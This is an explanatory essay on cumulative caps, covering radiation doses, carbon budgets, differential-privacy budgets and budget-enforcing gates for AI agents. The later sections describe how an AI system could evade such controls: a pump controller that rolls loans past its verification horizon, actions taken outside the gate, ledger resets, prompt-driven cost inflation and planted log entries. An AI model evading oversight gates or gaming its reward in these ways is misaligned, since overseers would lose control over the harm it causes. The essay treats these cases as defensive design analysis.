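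Under the linear no-threshold model, a loan would limit harm better than the special account. A worker who borrowed 50 mSv from next year would have the same lifetime total, while the special account can raise the total over forty years from 2,000 to 2,250 mSv. But the borrower would be unable to do any radiation work next year, and a new employer would have to honour a debt created by the previous one. A separate account avoids both problems and limits the extra dose to 250 mSv. Employers rarely use it because few workers come near the ordinary limit.

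### Germany's budget before 2030

A government that sets loose limits for the near future and strict ones for later is borrowing on behalf of people who cannot vote yet. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered such a plan in a decision of 24 March 2021. A 2019 law required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 and set yearly emission limits until then. For the years after 2030, it only required the government to set limits at a later date.

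The court compared those amounts with an estimate by the government's environmental advisers, who had put Germany's share of the global carbon budget at 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020. The law would allow about 6 gigatonnes of emissions by 2030, leaving about 0.7. If emissions were then about half a gigatonne a year, Germany would have to cut them to zero in less than three years to stay within its share.

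Nearly everything people do still causes emissions, so cuts that fast would severely restrict their freedom. The judges held that one generation may not use up large parts of the budget while bearing a mild burden if this leaves the next with a radical one. They based this on the complainants' existing rights, since the younger complainants would themselves live under the later restrictions.

The ruling left the emission amounts allowed up to 2030 in place, and the judges accepted that the estimate of 6.7 gigatonnes was uncertain. They gave parliament until the end of 2022 to specify how limits would fall after 2030. Parliament went further within months, setting targets of a 65 per cent cut by 2030, an 88 per cent cut by 2040 and net zero by 2045. In 2024 it relaxed the yearly limits on individual sectors, such as transport, and the government now checks progress against the total for all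 sectors together.

Kling and Rubin's model doesn't include the loss that concerned the court. They count the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from pollution, regardless of who bears them. A loan can be efficient by that measure and still be unfair, because the people who repay it never received it.

### Overshoot as a debt

With only about three years of current emissions left in the budget for 1.5 °C, many climate scenarios now involve exceeding that temperature and returning to it later by removing more carbon dioxide from the air than people emit. The excess emissions are in effect a loan against future removal. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that lowering the temperature by 0.1 °C takes about 220 gigatonnes of net removal (likely range 160 to 370).

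The world emits 42 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so it adds 220 gigatonnes in little more than five years. Removing that amount over fifty years would take 4.4 gigatonnes a year, on top of whatever is needed to cancel the remaining emissions. People now remove roughly 2 gigatonnes a year, nearly all of it by planting and restoring forests.

Removing a tonne of carbon dioxide may also not undo the effect of emitting one. In *Asymmetry in the climate–carbon cycle response to positive and negative CO₂ emissions* (2021), Zickfeld and colleagues used a climate model to simulate adding and removing pulses of carbon dioxide. Emissions raised the concentration in the air more than equal removals lowered it, and the gap widened with the size of the pulse. For a modest overshoot, this difference probably has little effect on average temperature.

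The lasting effects of a warmer period are more serious. Ice sheets that have melted take thousands of years to regrow, the sea goes on rising for centuries, and extinct species don't return. Charging interest on borrowed emissions can't make up for losses that later removal can't reverse. Schleussner and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (2024), found that lowering temperatures would reduce long-term risks, including sea-level rise, compared with only stabilizing them, but that a world that overshoots still ends up different from one that doesn't. If the climate proves more sensitive than expected, bringing the temperature down could take several hundred gigatonnes of carbon dioxide removal, and they doubt that this much will be feasible.

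#### Making emitters liable

Under most present rules, emitters owe nothing for exceeding the carbon budget. In *Operationalizing the net-negative carbon economy* (2021), Bednar and colleagues propose *carbon removal obligations*, which would require companies that emit beyond the budget to remove the same amount later and pay interest on the debt until they do. In the team's simulations, the interest leads to faster near-term emission cuts and to removal that starts earlier and grows less steeply.

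Interest has this effect because waiting is otherwise cheap. If removing a tonne costs €200 in fifty years, a company that discounts at 5 per cent needs to set aside only €17 today. With 2 per cent annual interest charged in tonnes, it would have to remove 2.7 tonnes and set aside €47. At 5 per cent interest, it would owe 11.5 tonnes and gain nothing by waiting.

Charging interest on borrowed allowance doesn't help if the company no longer exists in fifty years. Lyngfelt and colleagues (2024) suggest that emitters pay a deposit when they emit and get it back once they have removed the carbon dioxide. If the company fails, the state can use the deposit to pay someone else to remove it. The public loses money only if removal costs more than the deposit.

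### When the borrower or the rule ends first

Canada left the Kyoto Protocol on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the end of the first period. Its emissions were far above its limit, and its environment minister had said that buying enough credits to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. After withdrawing, Canada no longer had to make up the excess or the 30 per cent penalty. Repayment of a debt under the UK's Act would also depend on politics. Beament reports in *Government commits to 87% cut in UK’s climate emissions by 2040* that the government has committed to a budget for 2038 to 2042, while the Conservatives and Reform UK promise to abandon net zero policies.

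Economists assume this problem away with a *no-Ponzi condition*, under which a borrower can't keep covering old debts with new ones forever. Akao and Managi note that, without it, a firm in their model could pollute as much as it liked.

An AI system running the pumps could use the same scheme. Suppose its allowance is 0.24 units of wear a day, but it uses 0.3 units more than that and repays each loan by taking out a larger one. No loan is ever overdue, but the pipes, which can bear 1,000 units, fail after about five years.

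The engineers can prevent this by limiting the total debt to 40 units and requiring repayment within two years. The AI system's safety proof covers ten years, and the verifier checks that no loan becomes overdue in that period. But if the system borrows 40 units on day 3,000, repayment is due by day 3,730, eighty days after the proof ends, so the system can pass every check without repaying any of them.

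On day 3,650 the ledger shows 888 units used, the most the bucket allows, and a debt of 40. Together they make 928 units, 28 above the cap. If the gate has also been reading 10 per cent too low, which the engineers' margin allows for, the wear is about 1,020 units and the pipes have probably burst.

The AI system needn't intend any of this. If the engineers reward it for the electricity it saves over ten years, a loan due in year eleven doesn't reduce its reward. Applying the cap of 900 to actual wear, regardless of loans, would protect the pipes, but the system would reach the cap on day 3,533 and the gate would block all pumping for the last four months.

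A better rule ties the debt to what the system can still repay. The gentlest schedule uses 0.1 of the 0.24 units that arrive each day, so at most 0.14 a day can go towards a loan:

highest debt on day t = the smaller of 40 and 0.14 × (3,650 − t)

| Day | Highest debt allowed |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 40 units |
| 3,364 | 40 units |
| 3,500 | 21 units |
| 3,600 | 7 units |
| 3,650 | 0 |

The ceiling starts to fall 286 days before the end. The verifier can check this on each day of the ten years without predicting later events. A replacement AI system inherits both the debt and the ledger.

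The town may still want to use the pipes after the rule ends, and ending with no debt doesn't ensure that the pipes will have any life left. Leiby and Rubin account for this by adding a term for the damage that the remaining stock does after the last period. The engineers could require 182.5 units of wear to remain unused on day 3,650, enough to run the pumps on the gentlest schedule for another five years. The AI system could then use at most 717.5 of its 900 units in the first ten years, and the engineers would have to lower the bucket's daily rate from 0.24 to about 0.19.

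## Privacy budgets: a cumulative cap used in computing

Computer scientists use a cumulative cap in *differential privacy*, a method introduced in 2006 for limiting how much published statistics can reveal about any one person. The cap rests on a mathematical proof, while carbon budgets and radiation limits rest on estimates that scientists keep revising.

Suppose the town publishes figures from its household water meters, such as the number of households that used no water on a given day. A burglar who knows the readings of every household but one can work out by subtraction whether the last house was empty. The town can prevent this by adding random noise to the figure, and differential privacy measures how well the noise hides a single household.

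Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ in one household, and let M be the program that publishes the noisy figure. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

One household's record can make a result at most e^ε times as likely, where ε (epsilon) is the *privacy loss*. At ε = 0 the published figure doesn't depend on the records at all, so it is perfectly private but gives no information about them.

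One household changes a count by at most 1, so the town can reach a given ε by adding random noise with an average size of 1 / ε, drawn from a Laplace distribution (a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak). At ε = 0.1, the published count is off by 10 households on average.

The formula also limits how far a result can raise the burglar's estimate of the chance that a house was empty:

| ε | e^ε | Highest estimate, starting from 50% | Highest estimate, starting from 0.1% |
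|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% | 5% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99.995% | 96% |

### One hundred counts

Suppose the town publishes 100 different counts from the same day's records, each with fresh noise and ε = 0.1. The probability of two independent results is the product of their probabilities, so the factors multiply and the exponents add: e^0.1 × e^0.1 = e^0.2. Under this rule, called *basic composition*, the loss can reach 10 after 100 counts, and the burglar's estimate can rise from 0.1 per cent to 96 per cent. If the town published the same count 100 times, anyone could average the results and typically come within little more than one household of the true count.

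Basic composition assumes the worst case, in which every result points the burglar towards the truth. Noise often points the other way. At ε = 0.1 the average loss per count is at most about 0.005, a twentieth of the maximum. *Advanced composition* uses this to prove a lower total, in exchange for a small probability δ (delta) that the loss exceeds it. A version by Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, is

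total = √(2 × ln(1/δ) × sum of ε²) + ½ × sum of ε²

For the 100 counts, the squares add up to 100 × 0.01 = 1. If δ is one in a million, the total is 5.26 + 0.5 ≈ 5.8 instead of 10, and the burglar's estimate can rise from 0.1 per cent to only 24 per cent.

| Counts at ε = 0.1 | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 21.6 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 103 |

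Both bounds are valid, so the town can use the lower one. The advanced total grows roughly with the square root of the number of counts at first, but the second term, which is proportional to the number of counts, eventually becomes larger. A tighter composition bound delays when the total passes a cap, as lowering a rate limit does. With a cap of 10, the town can publish 270 counts instead of 100.

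The pipes don't have this advantage. A schedule that causes at most 1 unit of wear could also cause 1 unit on average, whereas a small ε guarantees that the average privacy loss is much smaller than ε.

### Filters and odometers

The original composition theorems require an analyst to fix the number of queries, and the ε of each, in advance. But analysts often choose the next query after seeing the last answer. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that keeps running queries until an answer exceeds a threshold. The program might run forever, so nobody can state its total privacy loss in advance.

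Rogers and colleagues defined two tools for tracking privacy loss in this situation. A *privacy filter* enforces a cumulative cap by cutting off access to the data before the loss exceeds a preset total. A *privacy odometer* sets no cap and only reports an upper bound on the loss so far, which the analyst can read at any time.

Adding up the ε values gives a valid bound for both a filter, which enforces a preset cap on total privacy loss, and an odometer, which tracks the running total. The advanced composition formula assumes the ε values were fixed in advance, so it does not always give a valid bound when the analyst chooses them along the way. Rogers and colleagues built a filter whose total grows as slowly as under advanced composition, though with larger constants. They also proved that an odometer's bound sometimes has to be looser than a filter's, because it must hold even if the analyst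 stops at the moment when chance has revealed the most. A filter's bound only has to hold for one total, chosen beforehand.

Whitehouse and colleagues later removed the filter's larger constants, so their formula holds even if the analyst chooses each ε along the way. With a cap of 10 and δ at one in a million, the squares of the ε values may add up to 2.71. Running 100 counts at ε = 0.1 leaves 1.71, which is enough for 170 more counts at 0.1, 682 at 0.05, or one at 1.3. The filter checks each query before running it, because nobody can take back a published answer.

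*Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Smith and Thakurta, 2022) proves that, for a variant of differential privacy based on normally distributed noise, a filter can add up the squared losses and compare the sum with a threshold. The privacy guarantee is the same whether the losses are chosen along the way or fixed in advance.

### Apple's daily allowance

In June 2016 Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to collect data such as which emoji people type. It uses *local* differential privacy, in which each device adds noise before sending anything, so the guarantee also protects users from Apple itself. Apple did not publish its values of ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked them out in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) by decompiling the software, tracing it as it ran, and changing its settings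 to see what happened.

The team found a small database with a balance for each type of data. Sending an item lowered the balance by one, and a daily task topped it up:

| Type of data | Loss per item | Items added per day | Loss allowed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | 16 |

Macs did not yet seem to collect the links, so their actual maximum loss was 6 a day. The maximum on the iPhone software of the time was 14. A loss of 1 or 2 per item was in line with academic practice, but a loss of 16 allows the probability of a given output to differ by a factor of almost 9 million depending on a person's data. Because the allowance renewed every day, the permitted total reached 5,840 after a year and kept growing without limit.

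Unused allowance also carried over. Someone who typed no emoji for twenty days could build up a balance of 20 and use it all within two days. In emissions terms, Apple had a rate limit with unlimited banking and no cumulative cap.

As one safeguard, Apple's software in effect stopped sending a type of data if somebody raised its loss per item above 2 in the settings. But Apple could raise the limits itself without telling anyone. Between two versions of macOS, it doubled the daily limit on new words. A test version of iOS 11 raised the allowed daily loss by at least 29. These figures are worst cases, and Apple removed user and device identifiers from the reports. Tang and colleagues left open how much removing the identifiers reduces the risk.

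Apple has since published its parameters, which the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines converts to daily figures in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. The maximum privacy loss per day is now 16 for new words, compared with 4 in 2017, and 4 for emoji, compared with 1. Across all the listed features, including health and web-browsing data, the total is 54 a day for someone who contributes the maximum to each. Apple also shuffles the reports, which probably reduces how much an outsider can learn. The limits still apply to each day separately.

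### How often budgets renew

Other companies also renew their budgets, at very different intervals. The last column of this table, based on Ted's list, adds up the losses for somebody who contributes in every period for a year:

| System | ε | Renewal | Sum over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, app use in Windows | 1.67 | Every 6 hours | 2,441 |
| Google, pandemic mobility reports | 2.64 | Daily | 964 |
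| Google, Environmental Insights Explorer | 2 | Weekly | 104 |
| LinkedIn, audience statistics | 34.9 for each analyst | Monthly | 419 |
| Microsoft, machine-learning standard | 4 | Every 6 months | 8 |

Microsoft's Windows figure is for local differential privacy, which also protects data from the company itself, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Advanced composition would lower these sums only a little, if at all, because it helps mainly when each loss is well below 1.

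Renewing the budget can be justified mathematically. If the town publishes one count for each street, the privacy losses don't add up, because each household lives on only one street. The same holds for days if the guarantee covers only one day of a household's records, so a budget of 1 that renews daily limits the loss for any single day's records to 1, however many years the town goes on publishing.

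Renewing the budget allows more accurate counts, because a permanent cap requires a lot of noise. Suppose the town publishes one count a day for ten years and keeps each household's total loss at or below 4. Even with advanced composition, each count would be wrong by about 85 households on average. If the budget of 4 renewed every year, the average error would be 27, and if it renewed every day, the error would be less than one. Old data may also become less sensitive. For example, a burglar has no use for knowing that a house was empty five years ago.

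Renewing a privacy budget may leave people's habits exposed. If a family goes away every weekend, a daily guarantee hides an absence on any one Saturday but may not hide the pattern over fifty of them. LinkedIn's monthly reports on popular skills each have a privacy loss of 0.1 per user but look back over five years. Skills that a user never changes therefore appear in sixty reports, with a total loss of 6.

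*Your bids are showing* (2026) describes the same problem in electricity markets, where power plants' offers are published without names but outsiders can identify the plants. Plants make offers on most days, so privacy losses would add up if each day's offers were protected separately and published daily. The paper instead proposes giving each plant a yearly privacy budget, for example 4 or 10, divided among twelve monthly releases of two statistics each. Averaging over a month before adding noise keeps the figures useful. But the budget renews every year, so a plant's total could reach 40 or 100 in ten years.

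A rolling window is another compromise. *Infinite Stream Estimation under Personalized w-Event Privacy* (2025) applies one budget to every span of w consecutive periods. If one period uses three periods' shares of the budget, the next two can only republish old values. This prevents a burst of use around a reset date, but the lifetime total still grows.

### One budget for many releases

A company that gives each project its own privacy budget can stay within every budget and still reveal too much about one customer. *DPolicy* (2025) manages releases together, with a total budget per user and a second limit of 3 for each month of a user's data. In its tests, an earlier system named Cohere exceeded the monthly limit once the total budget was high enough, because it couldn't distinguish requests about the same month from those about different months.

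*A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (Ponte and Ferecatu, 2026) applies a company-wide privacy budget to experiments on a shopping website. Recommendations can reveal a customer's interests to outside trackers, and showing some recommendations at random hides those interests. Less random experiments use more of the budget. In simulations of 78 experiments based on data from the fashion retailer ASOS, giving more of a fixed budget to the experiments that gained most from it often produced many more clicks than splitting it equally, especially when the company-wide budget was between 5 and 20.

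Economists make the same argument for emissions trading, but trading in sulphur dioxide moved some of the damage to more crowded areas. A similar shift can't push a customer above the limit here, because the company-wide budget covers even someone who takes part in all 78 experiments. Most customers take part in only a few, so their total privacy loss is lower.

Nobody adds up a person's privacy losses across companies. In the United States, a radiation worker's new employer must find out what dose the worker received earlier that year, but Apple, Google and Microsoft have no similar duty. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that overlapping uses of the same data can make the true ε higher than the published figures.

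A public registry would at least let outsiders add up the total privacy loss. Howarth, Altman and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) built a prototype with 21 entries, described in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*. Only the most detailed of their form's three levels covers how often the budget renews, so a company could register an ε of 4 without disclosing whether it applies to a day or a decade.

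### Why this cap is easier to enforce

Privacy loss is measured in a unit set by a mathematical definition, so a loss of 0.1 means the same for water meter data as for emoji data. By contrast, a regulator who wants to add up phosphorus and sewage has to decide how much of one equals how much of the other. An exact answer to a query has unlimited privacy loss, so it can't be counted as zero, whereas the separate steps of the agent's credential leak were each counted as zero.

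The total is also a proven bound on the privacy loss from any way of combining the answers, including ways nobody has thought of. Further analysis of a published figure adds no loss, whatever computers or other data an attacker obtains later. The ledger therefore records the full loss on the day of publication, as radiation rules count the committed dose in the year of intake.

Finally, whoever holds the data can put every release through one program that adds the noise and tracks how much of the budget has been used. No river authority has this kind of control over every field and pipe. If the budget runs out, the program can refuse the next query without cutting off anyone's water supply.

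These advantages disappear when a company publishes something outside the program. Facebook left out regions with fewer than 300 users from its mobility maps, apparently without adding noise to that decision. LinkedIn prepared part of its skills data without differential privacy, which, as Ted points out, makes an exact guarantee impossible. The theorem also doesn't cover software errors.

### How large may ε be?

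The theorem doesn't determine the size of the cap. Cynthia Dwork, who co-invented differential privacy, suggested values such as 0.01 or 0.1, or in some cases about 0.7 or 1.1. According to *A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses* (2021), early researchers thought that even 2 or 3 would release too much. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), a critique of the 2020 US census, puts the census's ε at 39.91, which allows a factor of about 200 quadrillion. It also quotes Frank McSherry, another co-inventor, on a value of 14 at Apple: "Anything much bigger than one is not a very reassuring guarantee."

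Khavkin and Toch (2025), in *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*, surveyed 140 systems in use and found a median ε of 2.7 for companies and 5.8 for governments and non-profit organisations, compared with 0.1 in academic research. They converted repeated collection to daily figures where they could, so totals over longer periods are higher. Experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) gave common values from 0.001 to 20. Several considered 4 or less ideal, and one said that anything above 10 offers basically no privacy.

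ε caps what an attacker could learn, so a large value doesn't show that anyone has lost their privacy. *Your bids are showing* notes that real attackers learn far less than the cap allows. But at the census's 39.91 the theorem rules out almost nothing, and any protection comes from the practical difficulty of an attack. The period matters as much as the number. The census figure covers a release made once a decade, while a budget of 4 that renews daily adds up to more than that by the tenth day.

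After twenty years of talks on differential privacy, the first question Dwork gets from general audiences is still how to choose ε, according to Harvard's engineering school. Khavkin and Toch describe this as mainly a question of social choice and policy, not a strictly technical one. The ICRP faced a similar choice in setting its dose limit, but it had an estimated risk of death for each level of dose. Nobody has comparable estimates for ε, because the harm depends on what the data reveal and who wants to know. For example, a 5 per cent chance that a house is empty may not interest a burglar, but a 5 per cent chance that somebody has a serious illness might matter to an insurer.

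Even a very small ε limits only the risk that a household's own record adds. If the published counts show that a street is mostly empty in August, a burglar may go there, and a family on that street faces the same risk whether or not the counts included its meter.

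## Enforcing a cumulative limit on an AI system, step by step

A privacy filter blocks any query whose privacy loss would exceed the remaining budget. The gate on the town's pumps can work the same way if it stores the remaining budget in the system's state, along with facts such as the water level and the date.

### The gate and its proof

Let b(t) be the remaining budget after step t, starting at b(0) = B. At each step the *planner*, the part of the AI system that chooses actions, proposes one. The action would cause some harm c(t), which nobody knows exactly in advance. The gate calculates an upper bound u(t), which is never negative, and allows the action only if

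u(t) ≤ b(t − 1)

It then subtracts the bound before the action starts:

b(t) = b(t − 1) − u(t)

If the bound doesn't fit, the gate blocks the action, leaves the budget as it was and runs a fallback that causes no harm.

Under this rule the total harm never exceeds B. The proof is by induction and shows that after every step

c(1) + c(2) + … + c(t) + b(t) ≤ B, with b(t) ≥ 0

Before the first step there is no harm and b(0) = B, so the statement holds. Suppose it holds after step t − 1. If the gate blocks the next action, neither the harm nor the budget changes. If it allows the action, the harm grows by c(t) and the budget shrinks by u(t), which is at least as large, so their sum cannot grow. The budget never falls below zero, because the gate allows an action only if u(t) fits within it. The statement therefore holds after every step, and since b(t) is never negative, the harm is at most B.

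The argument doesn't depend on how the planner chooses its actions. The total would stay within B even if the planner were badly trained, under an attacker's control or fully informed about the gate's code.

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proves a version of the result for bounds that may fail. If all the bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ, the total stays within the budget with at least that probability. This condition is hard to meet when a rule covers a long period. To be 99 per cent sure that 3,650 daily bounds all hold, engineers can require each one to fail at most once in 365,000 cases.

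Chen counts toward the limit only the risk an action adds compared with a safe default, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The contract fixes the default in advance. Otherwise an operator could compare a risky pumping schedule with an even riskier one, and almost none of its risk would count.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) tested such a gate with three language models that proposed changes to a live database. At a low budget, none of the models caused a loss, although they differed in how many further actions they proposed after a refusal. Some of this safety came from doing less, because a gate with a low budget also refuses a lot of work. Across four test environments, the budget needed to release half of the agents' authority varied from 289 to 6,457 units, so a budget that suits one use is a poor guide for another.

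### What the proof assumes

The first assumption is that every bound is true. The proof moves the whole problem of predicting harm into u(t).

The second is that every action with effects goes through the gate. If the AI system can also open valves through a maintenance program, or email a contractor who opens them, the gate doesn't count that wear. Chen counts changes to listed parts of the outside world, such as payments, databases and messages to third parties, toward the limit when the agent can't quickly and freely reverse them. The model's internal reasoning doesn't count.

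The third assumption is that nobody can reset or duplicate the ledger. If the town's computer fails on day 500 and the operators restore a backup from day 400, the AI system regains the wear allowance it used in those hundred days. Subtracting the bound before the action starts helps with smaller failures, because a crash halfway through then wastes some allowance instead of creating any. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, adds that confirming the same action twice must have the same effect as confirming it once, and that the ledger must identify for certain which agent's allowance to reduce.

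The fourth is that a harmless fallback always exists. At the pumps it doesn't, since even the gentlest schedule wears the pipes by 0.1 units a day and stopping the pumps leaves the town without water. The engineers therefore reserve enough budget to run the gentlest schedule until the end. On day t, the gate allows a schedule only if

u(t) ≤ b(t − 1) − 0.1 × (3,650 − t)

With a cap of 900 units, this sets aside about 365 at the start. An AI system could then use 1 unit a day for 594 days. After that, the gate would allow only the gentlest schedule for the remaining eight years or so. The town would keep its water and its pipes but lose nearly all the benefit of the AI system.

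Other agents need a reserve too. If an agent stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new database, the company may be unable to use either copy. Before the agent begins, the gate should reserve enough of the limit to undo the move. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) has a related rule for compute budgets, with one condition that prevents an agent from exceeding its budget and another that prevents it from using up the budget without leaving any recoverable output.

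### Limiting expected harm

A true upper bound on an action's harm can be very high. If a schedule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting a main, and the engineers count a burst as 500 units of harm, the gate has to deduct 500 units from the budget. The gate could instead deduct the expected harm, 0.5 units, but this gives a weaker guarantee because it limits the average harm over many runs, not the harm in any one run. A budget of 900 units would then allow 1,800 such schedules, which would burst 1.8 mains on average.

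Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) state the condition in *CASEL*. Suppose the expected harm at each step, given what the system knows at the time, is at most the charge for that step. If the charges never add up to more than B, the expected total harm is at most B. The actions don't have to be independent, because expected values add up whether or not they are. If the expected total harm is at most 1 unit, the chance of 20 units or more is at most 5 per cent.

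Zhang and colleagues call their result "conditional accounting, not a reliability guarantee". The condition is that the charge at every step must be at least the true expected harm, so an estimate that is right on average isn't enough.

One simulation tested a ledger on 6,000 runs of 20 actions each, repeated 20 times. For each action, the system multiplied an estimated chance of failure by an estimated severity. It then ran the action directly, had it checked, tried it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment) or asked a human for approval. The ledger added up these risk estimates for the actions that ran directly and stopped direct execution when the total reached the budget.

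Severe failures occurred in 11.8 per cent of runs with the ledger and 7.0 per cent without it, using the same amount of computing. Once the ledger was full, harmless late actions were sent for extra checks, which left less computing for checking riskier actions. The version with the ledger also requested human approval about half as often. When both versions requested it equally often, they performed about equally well.

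The condition in the proof failed on 54 per cent of the directly executed actions, which is roughly what to expect when a ledger charges best estimates. Harm from these actions exceeded the smaller of two budgets by 10 per cent and the larger by 2 per cent. About half of all harm came from actions that had gone through a check, and the ledger didn't count that harm. The simulation doesn't test a ledger with true upper bounds, and it assumes how well each check works, but it shows what can happen with the kind of estimate developers are most likely to have.

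#### Errors that partly cancel

A gate can also charge its forecast for each action and calculate how far the forecasts could be wrong in total. Besanson (2026), in *Green SARC*, does this for agents' use of tokens (the units of text that language models process), money and carbon. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, after any number k of actions,

actual total ≤ forecast total + k × μ + σ × √(2k × ln(1/δ))

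Here μ is the average error per action and σ measures how widely the errors spread around it. If the gate's wear forecasts are right on average and σ is 0.05 units, the formula allows for about 9 units of excess wear over ten years at δ = 1 per cent. The printed formula leaves out a slowly growing term that it needs to hold for every k at once. Including that term, as Besanson's appendix does, raises the 9 units to about 11. That is far below the engineers' margin of 100 units, but a constant error, such as that of the faulty pressure sensor, adds to this total through μ.

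The formula assumes that very large errors are rare. Besanson checked the forecasts against 42,028 responses from real ChatGPT conversations, found that the errors were skewed, and warns against relying on the formula in a deployed system. Besanson suggests using a bound based on the measured variation instead, but the running gate doesn't include it yet.

The tests covered a simpler gate that checks one action at a time against the remaining budget:

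| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Simulated costs, gate | No run exceeded the budget, and the gate used 99.9% of it |
| Simulated costs, fixed penalty per unit of cost instead of a gate | 91.5% of runs exceeded the budget |
| 50,000 real requests to language models, with half the tokens they normally use | No overspending, but the gate allowed only 36% of requests |
| Prompts written to make the model produce eight times as much text | The gate allowed all of them, and they cost 3.8 times its bound |

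The penalty was the right size on average, but it did not change with the remaining budget. The last row shows what happens when the first assumption fails. An attacker who can make the bound wrong can exceed the limit without breaking the gate.

### Training the planner with a budget

The idea of including the remaining budget in the state comes from *constrained reinforcement learning*, which trains an AI system by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a total cost below a limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) adds a "remaining damage budget" to the state and argues that the system needs no other record of past damage to choose well. *Sauté RL* (2022) requires the budget to stay at or above zero after every step, so the system can learn to take more care as the budget shrinks.

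Recent work relaxes some of the early assumptions. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) handles an uncertain model of the world, and *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) handles tasks that never end. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) calculates in advance whether each remaining budget is enough to finish safely, and removes actions that would leave too little budget. This generalizes the reserve for the gentlest schedule.

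*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains language-model agents that read their remaining budget in the text they receive. The environment subtracts what each turn used only after the turn ends, so a turn can exceed the budget. If it does, the agent loses reward.

A trained planner that is given its balance can still make mistakes, so the town would want the gate as well. Training makes the gate less disruptive because the planner proposes fewer schedules that the gate has to block.

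### The regulators' devices at the pumps

The engineers already count the wear an action will cause after the verification horizon, as radiation rules require for the committed dose. For example, if the AI system proposes a script that flushes a main every night and causes 0.02 units of wear each time, the script would cause 0.6 units during a thirty-day check but 73 units over ten years.

The gate can charge the script's full ten-year total of 73 units, or it can approve a version that deletes itself after thirty days and charge 0.6. Each renewal requires a new charge. Unlike plutonium that a worker has inhaled, software can have an expiry date, so the town rarely has to charge for the full ten years. The computer that runs the script has to enforce the date, because an AI system that could extend it would not be charged for the extra nights. Chen's and Mohammadi's charges both cover harm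 only up to a fixed horizon, so later harm would need the same treatment.

#### Windows and peaks

The gate can enforce the engineers' list of windows and ceilings by keeping a balance for each. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari et al., 2026) combines such limits for agents that use software tools. A user's request might allow at most $200 per transfer and at most three emails in total. In the paper's example, an attacker plants a log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service down.

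RATION enforces the user's own limits strictly. It also uses past runs of similar tasks to set limits on an agent's total activity, at a level that 95 per cent of harmless runs stayed below. Each time an agent passes one of these limits, the system asks it to reconsider and raises the limit by half, so after five interruptions the limit is 7.6 times its original level. Raising the limit is sensible for a warning that about one harmless run in twenty would trigger, but it doesn't cap the total.

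Limits that renew with each time window, used alone, are also vulnerable to attackers who spread out their activity. In one of Mohammadi's simulations, an attack spread across three windows, each with a renewed budget, got 72 per cent of its transfers through. The pumps' cap of 900 units prevents this because it never renews.

#### Refunds and reserves

If the gate's bounds are on average a quarter higher than the true wear, the ledger reaches 900 units when the true wear is only 720. After an inspection, the engineers can replace old bounds with tighter ones and subtract the difference from the ledger. The proof still holds as long as the new bounds are also true upper bounds.

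The rules for credits and banked allowance apply to this refund too, so the engineers enter it themselves and approve each withdrawal.

#### Emergencies without loans

The proof fails if the AI system can borrow, because borrowing lets the balance fall below zero. If the system can borrow 40 units, the total can reach B + 40.

Mohammadi handles emergencies through a separate account that a human authority controls, like the planned special exposures for radiation workers. In a simulation of purchasing agents, the authority could approve up to 50 exceptions in each period. With these exceptions, the agents could still make 93 per cent of the purchases they proposed after a rush had used up the budget. The exceptions added $75,000 of possible losses to a limit of $250,000, so they need their own cap. The town would have to set aside its emergency units from the 900, because the other 100 cover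 errors in the gate's estimates.

### One ledger for every copy

If the town runs three copies of the AI system on the same pipe network and gives each its own budget of 900 units, the copies can use 2,700 together. They need to share one ledger and reserve allowance before using it. Without reservations, two copies could see a balance of 0.6 units at the same moment and each start a schedule that uses 0.5.

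Mohammadi simulated a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company accepted at most $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. A price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. When a separate gate checked each order, losses exceeded the limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. A shared ledger charged each order 52 per cent of its value, a share that the actual loss would exceed only one time in twenty. Losses then stayed within the limit in every run, averaging about half of it.

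The gap grew with the number of agents. With ten agents the separate gates were safe, but with a thousand the losses reached 48 times the limit. Stopping all purchases once losses reached the limit also failed when news of the losses arrived late, and losses ended at 2.2 times the limit. The simulation uses invented prices, but the result follows from the arithmetic, because separate gates cannot add up the orders.

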